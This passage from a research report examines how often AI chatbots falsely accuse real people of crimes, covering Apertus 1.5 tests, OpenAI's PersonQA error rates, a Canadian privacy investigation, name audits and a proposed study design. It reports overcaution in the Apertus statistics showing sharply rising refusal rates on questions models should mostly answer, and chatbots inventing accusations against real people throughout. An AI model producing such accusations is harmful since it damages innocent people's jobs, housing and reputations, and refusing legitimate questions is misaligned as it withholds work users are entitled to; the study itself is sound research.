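None of the 15 cases is known to have come to light because an employer turned down a job applicant, a landlord rejected a tenant or somebody cancelled a date. It is still fairly safe to infer that such victims exist. MacIsaac's hosts checked a name, believed a false summary and acted on it, and Wolf River says its customers did the same. Employers, landlords and people about to meet a stranger have similar reasons to check, and they rarely have to explain a refusal. The number of such victims is much harder to guess, because many applicants are private people a chatbot would decline to discuss, and some readers will look for a second source before they believe an accusation of murder.

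The geography of the cases also suggests that some are missing. Every known victim comes from North America, Australia or north-western Europe, and none from Asia, Africa, Latin America or southern or eastern Europe. The reason isn't documented. Chatbots may be less widely used in some of these places, but it would be strange if they made no false accusations there. Models are usually trained on less text in smaller languages, and if scarce information leads to false accusations, speakers of those languages should be at greater risk. Their cases are also less likely to reach the English-language press. When Popchanovska and colleagues used a second language model to check a sample of the extracted responses, 87% were faithful to the articles, and the errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English. So even a case reported in a local newspaper is more likely to be garbled in a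 study of this kind.

People with common names should be especially likely to be mistaken for a namesake, yet Battle is the only documented victim whose full name nearly matches a convicted person's. A very common name may give some protection, since readers may assume that the conviction belongs to someone else with that name. But victims may assume the same and never complain. Those who do may still have trouble in court, because a plaintiff must show that the statement refers to them. Battle could point to a summary that correctly described his career before falsely attributing another man's conviction to him. If a summary contains only a very common name and a crime, the victim may be unable to prove that it was about them, even if they lost a job because of it.

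## Tests that ask models about many people

Researchers can choose people in advance, ask a model about each of them and count the false accusations, without waiting for victims to come forward. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a large group, but several tests measure something close to it.

### A Swiss test of private people

The closest is a test of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models that Swiss public research institutions released in October 2026. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the developers tested the models for "private person defamation" before the release. They asked about private people and looked for answers that identified a real person but got that person's life wrong. They also used a two-stage prompt about a lawsuit that never existed, to see whether the models would go along with it. They used both methods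 in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, the last chosen as an example of a language with relatively little training text.

The models declined the vast majority of requests about private people. When they answered, they added disclaimers or wrote something that a reader couldn't reasonably connect with a real person. They rejected the false lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian.

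Serbian was the exception in other tests too. In Serbian, the models failed to warn users consistently about harmful health advice and refused fewer requests about weapons. The weakness therefore probably arises because training to reject bad requests and false premises carries over poorly to smaller languages. Lawsuits probably have little to do with it. These results are some of the first direct evidence that speakers of smaller languages face a higher risk of false accusations, although they come from one language and one family of models.

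Xu and colleagues don't give rates or say how many people the testers asked about. They report that results varied a lot from name to name, as one would expect if some names were more familiar to the models than others.

The refusals may also reflect a general caution. On a hard set of questions that models should mostly answer, the smaller Apertus model refused 81.5%, up from 7.6% before the final stages of training, and the larger one refused 67.6%, up from 24.7%. Some of these questions deserve a refusal, so the levels mean little, but the increase is large. A chatbot that declines less often would presumably protect private people less well. The test also left out semi-public people, who are probably at greater risk.

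### PersonQA

OpenAI has published error rates for questions about people, though not for accusations. Its PersonQA test checks models' answers against publicly available facts. In April 2025 it reported results for two new models, o3 and o4-mini, and an older one, o1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, out of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
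| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming that "right" and "wrong" are shares of all the questions. OpenAI seems to count this way. On SimpleQA, another of its tests, o4-mini got 20% right and 79% wrong, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that the model declined to answer 1%. These figures add up to 100%.

The newer o3 made twice as many errors as o1, mainly because it answered far more of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, it got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI also attributes the result to o3 making more claims overall, but says the cause needs more research. Companies can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. On SimpleQA, the later model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions.

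Techzine gives an error rate of 19% on PersonQA for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months before o3, so the rate didn't fall steadily from one model to the next. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI appeared to have shared no further details of the test, so outsiders can't tell whom it covers, how famous those people are, or whether any question concerns a crime.

### What the Canadian privacy commissioners found

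In May 2026 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a three-year investigation into ChatGPT. It focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the false accusations against Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records that the commissioners asked OpenAI how accurate these models were about individuals. OpenAI first cited an outside study that found a 3% error rate, but that study tested how well models summarise a document they are given. OpenAI then confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of the two models' statements about people.

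The commissioners also tried ChatGPT themselves, and it produced a false statement that an academic had taken part in a particular research project. It repeated the claim when they asked it to confirm. The commissioners cite press reports of false claims about bribery and sexual harassment, but they didn't measure how often ChatGPT produces such claims.

The federal and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI had broken their laws on accuracy. British Columbia's commissioner found the same where someone used an answer to make a decision about the person it described or passed it to another organisation. Quebec's accuracy rule applies only when a business uses information to make a decision about someone, and the province's commission found no evidence that ChatGPT had done so.

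OpenAI responded with newer figures. Without web access, PersonQA accuracy averaged 41% across models, ranging from 15.5% for a small open model to 70% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI also gave results for GPT-5-Thinking, which its *GPT-5 System Card* describes as the successor to o3. When the model wrote biographies of notable people, its error rate was 3.7% without web browsing and 1.0% with it. These are the most recent figures in the Canadian report, but GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

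The biography figures look much better than the PersonQA ones partly because they come from FActScore, which scores individual claims rather than whole biographies. If each biography contains 30 claims and errors are independent, about 68% of biographies would contain at least one error at an error rate of 3.7% per claim. At 1.0%, about 26% would.

The federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI had reduced its errors and considered the accuracy complaint conditionally resolved. But the evidence concerned notable people, and the improvement could be much smaller for semi-public people.

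### Audits with ordinary people's names

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had 303 ordinary residents of the European Union test their own names on GPT-4o. Each participant chose three of 50 personal details, such as eye colour or place of birth, and entered the true answers. The researchers' program then gave GPT-4o sentences with the last word cut short, such as "Marit Oskolund lives in Be", and told it to complete the word. The program used several wordings, and the cut-short word was either the first two characters of the true answer or one of 20 random pairs of characters.

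The model's top guess was right 45% of the time. It did best on details it could infer from a name or guess from what is common, such as a person's sex (94%). It got only about 7% of occupations and 4% of dates of birth right.

This method could measure false accusations, because the 50 details included convictions, place of detention and the number of people killed. But only three participants chose convictions, and one chose place of detention. Eight chose the number of people killed, and seven reported that the answer was correct. These numbers are too small to give a rate. People seem to avoid the questions that matter most here. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that people in a separate survey worried most about a model producing their phone number, medical conditions or address, yet fewer than 3% of the tool's users checked the first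 two. Researchers studying accusations would have to choose the questions themselves.

The audit provides some evidence on prominence, because Staufer and Morehouse also tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They measured "confidence", meaning how strongly a model settled on one answer across different wordings. It was generally high for the famous people and lower for the invented ones. With GPT-4o, the ordinary participants fell in between, in two clusters, possibly because some had left far more traces online than others. Answers were right 61% of the time for details that participants had seen or put online, and 32% of the time for other details.

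The models' confident answers were sometimes wrong. Several models kept answering "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person writes with. An earlier paper, *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025), explains that models tend to group rarely mentioned people together, which makes it harder to recover details specific to each person. If a model guesses a typical trait for someone it can't distinguish from others, it might also guess a typical news story, but none of these studies tested that.

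Having a common name made little difference. Participants who considered their name common got correct answers 50% of the time, compared with 46% for those with rare names. This isn't strong evidence against the namesake explanation, because that explanation depends on having a notorious namesake rather than many harmless ones, and a namesake's crimes wouldn't affect a model's guess about someone's eye colour.

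Accuracy depended more on what a name suggested about its owner's background. It was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for the others. If models infer a background from a name, they could also learn to associate that background with crime. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found a related bias when they asked models for advice about a named person and varied only the name. They used 40 names that people strongly associate with a particular race and sex. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for those associated with Black women.

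That doesn't establish whether models falsely accuse men or women more often. It might well be men, because most people the news describes as violent criminals are men. Researchers could test this by asking models "Who is X?" for the same 40 names and counting the invented crimes.

### Why an error rate is not a defamation rate

None of these figures measures how often a chatbot falsely accuses someone. That depends on three numbers:

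false accusations = Q × e × d

Q is the number of questions people ask about others, e is the share of answers that contain an error, and d is the share of those wrong answers that contain a false accusation. PersonQA and the biography tests help estimate e but not d.

Even a very low rate of false accusations can produce many victims. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada in January 2024. If three million people each asked one question a month about somebody, they would ask 36 million questions a year. If 40% of the answers contained an error, and one in 40,000 of those errors was an accusation, then one answer in 100,000 would falsely accuse someone, or 360 answers a year in Canada alone. A researcher who asked about 1,000 people once each would have a 1% chance of finding a false accusation, and would need about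 300,000 answers for a 95% chance.

A model with a lower error rate can still falsely accuse more people. Suppose that only 10% of another model's answers contain an error, but one in 1,000 of those errors is an accusation. It would falsely accuse ten times as many people as the first model.

This matters particularly when models search the web. Browsing cut GPT-5-Thinking's error rate in biographies by almost three quarters. But in the documented cases, answers based on search mostly attached real accusations to the wrong person. If browsing also made each remaining error four times as likely to be an accusation, the number of false accusations would stay about the same.

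### A study that could separate the explanations

Testing the four explanations requires a study that varies the circumstances one at a time. Eugene Volokh's trials in 2023 suggested that wording might matter, but he asked only a handful of questions. A larger study could start with three levels of prominence, measured by how many web pages discuss a person. At each level, half the people would share a name with a convicted criminal. Within each half, some would have written about or exposed crimes. Sports reporters would make a good comparison group for court reporters, because they have bylines on about as many articles.

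This gives 12 groups (3 × 2 × 2). With 250 people in each, the test would cover 3,000 people. Researchers would ask a person question and an accusation question about each person, with search on and off, and run each combination in 20 fresh sessions. That makes 240,000 answers, or 5,000 for each combination of group, wording and search setting.

If the average rate were one in 100,000, the researchers would find only two or three false accusations in the whole study. But if the explanations are right, some groups would have much higher rates. If 1% of answers about people with a convicted namesake contained a false accusation, each set of 5,000 answers would contain about 50. The researchers should also count how many different people those 50 concern, since one person could account for 20 of them.

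Open models allow a more sensitive test, because researchers can calculate the probability of a sentence without waiting for the model to write it. The audit by Staufer and Morehouse adapts a method that compares a named person with an unnamed one. Applied to accusations, the score would be:

score = log P(accusation | name) − log P(accusation | "This person")

A score of zero means the name makes no difference. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means the name makes the accusation ten times as probable. The score would reveal small differences between court reporters and sports reporters, but an increase from one in a billion to one in 100 million would hardly matter. The method also works only for answers the model gives from memory.

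The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Most at risk | Question | Effect of search | Content of the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce information | Semi-public people, or private people if the model rarely declines | A person question is enough | Fewer accusations | Matches no real case and changes between sessions |
| Namesake | People with a convicted namesake, especially one who is better known | A person question is enough | Probably more accusations | Matches the namesake's crime |
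| Proximity to wrongdoing | Court reporters and whistleblowers | A person question is enough | Uncertain, since search finds profiles as well as crime stories | Matches a crime the person reported or exposed |
| The question | People at every level of prominence | Accusation questions produce nearly all the false accusations | Fewer accusations, if the pages mention no wrongdoing | Matches the wrong in the question |

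How the factors combine would be at least as informative as their separate effects. Suppose an accusation question raises the rate from 0.1% to 2% for semi-public people but leaves it at 0.01% for well-known ones. The question would then matter only when the model knew little about the person, and cases like Marsha Blackburn's would be rare exceptions. If the question multiplied both rates by 20, fame would still give some protection, but it wouldn't reduce the question's relative effect.

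List questions need a separate test, in which researchers record which innocent people the model names. If the fourth explanation is right, the model should most often name the group's most frequently mentioned members.

*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), a study of how to detect criminal insults and defamation automatically, divides the German legal test into steps that researchers could adapt to score the answers. They could check whether an answer targets an identifiable person, could reduce that person's social standing, and makes a factual claim that a court could find true or untrue. They would then have to check whether the claim is false. They should record refusals separately, because a model that declines everything would make no false accusations but would also provide no evidence about the four explanations.

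Shared names complicate these tests. If the question is only "Who is Marit Oskolund?", an answer about the Marit Oskolund who was convicted may be true. Adding "the librarian from Bergen" identifies the right woman, but Staufer and colleagues warn that extra context can itself push a model towards stereotypes. The study should therefore use both versions of the question. If the namesake explanation is right, adding the description should remove many of the false accusations.

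Researchers also shouldn't rely on known victims. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it may block a person's name if it can't correct a verified error about them. A test of known victims would therefore partly measure which of them had complained.

Even a study this large wouldn't establish which explanation accounts for most real victims, because that also depends on how often people ask each kind of question, which only the companies' logs could show. If accusation questions were 20 times as likely as neutral ones to produce a false accusation, but people asked them only a hundredth as often, neutral questions would still produce five times as many false accusations.
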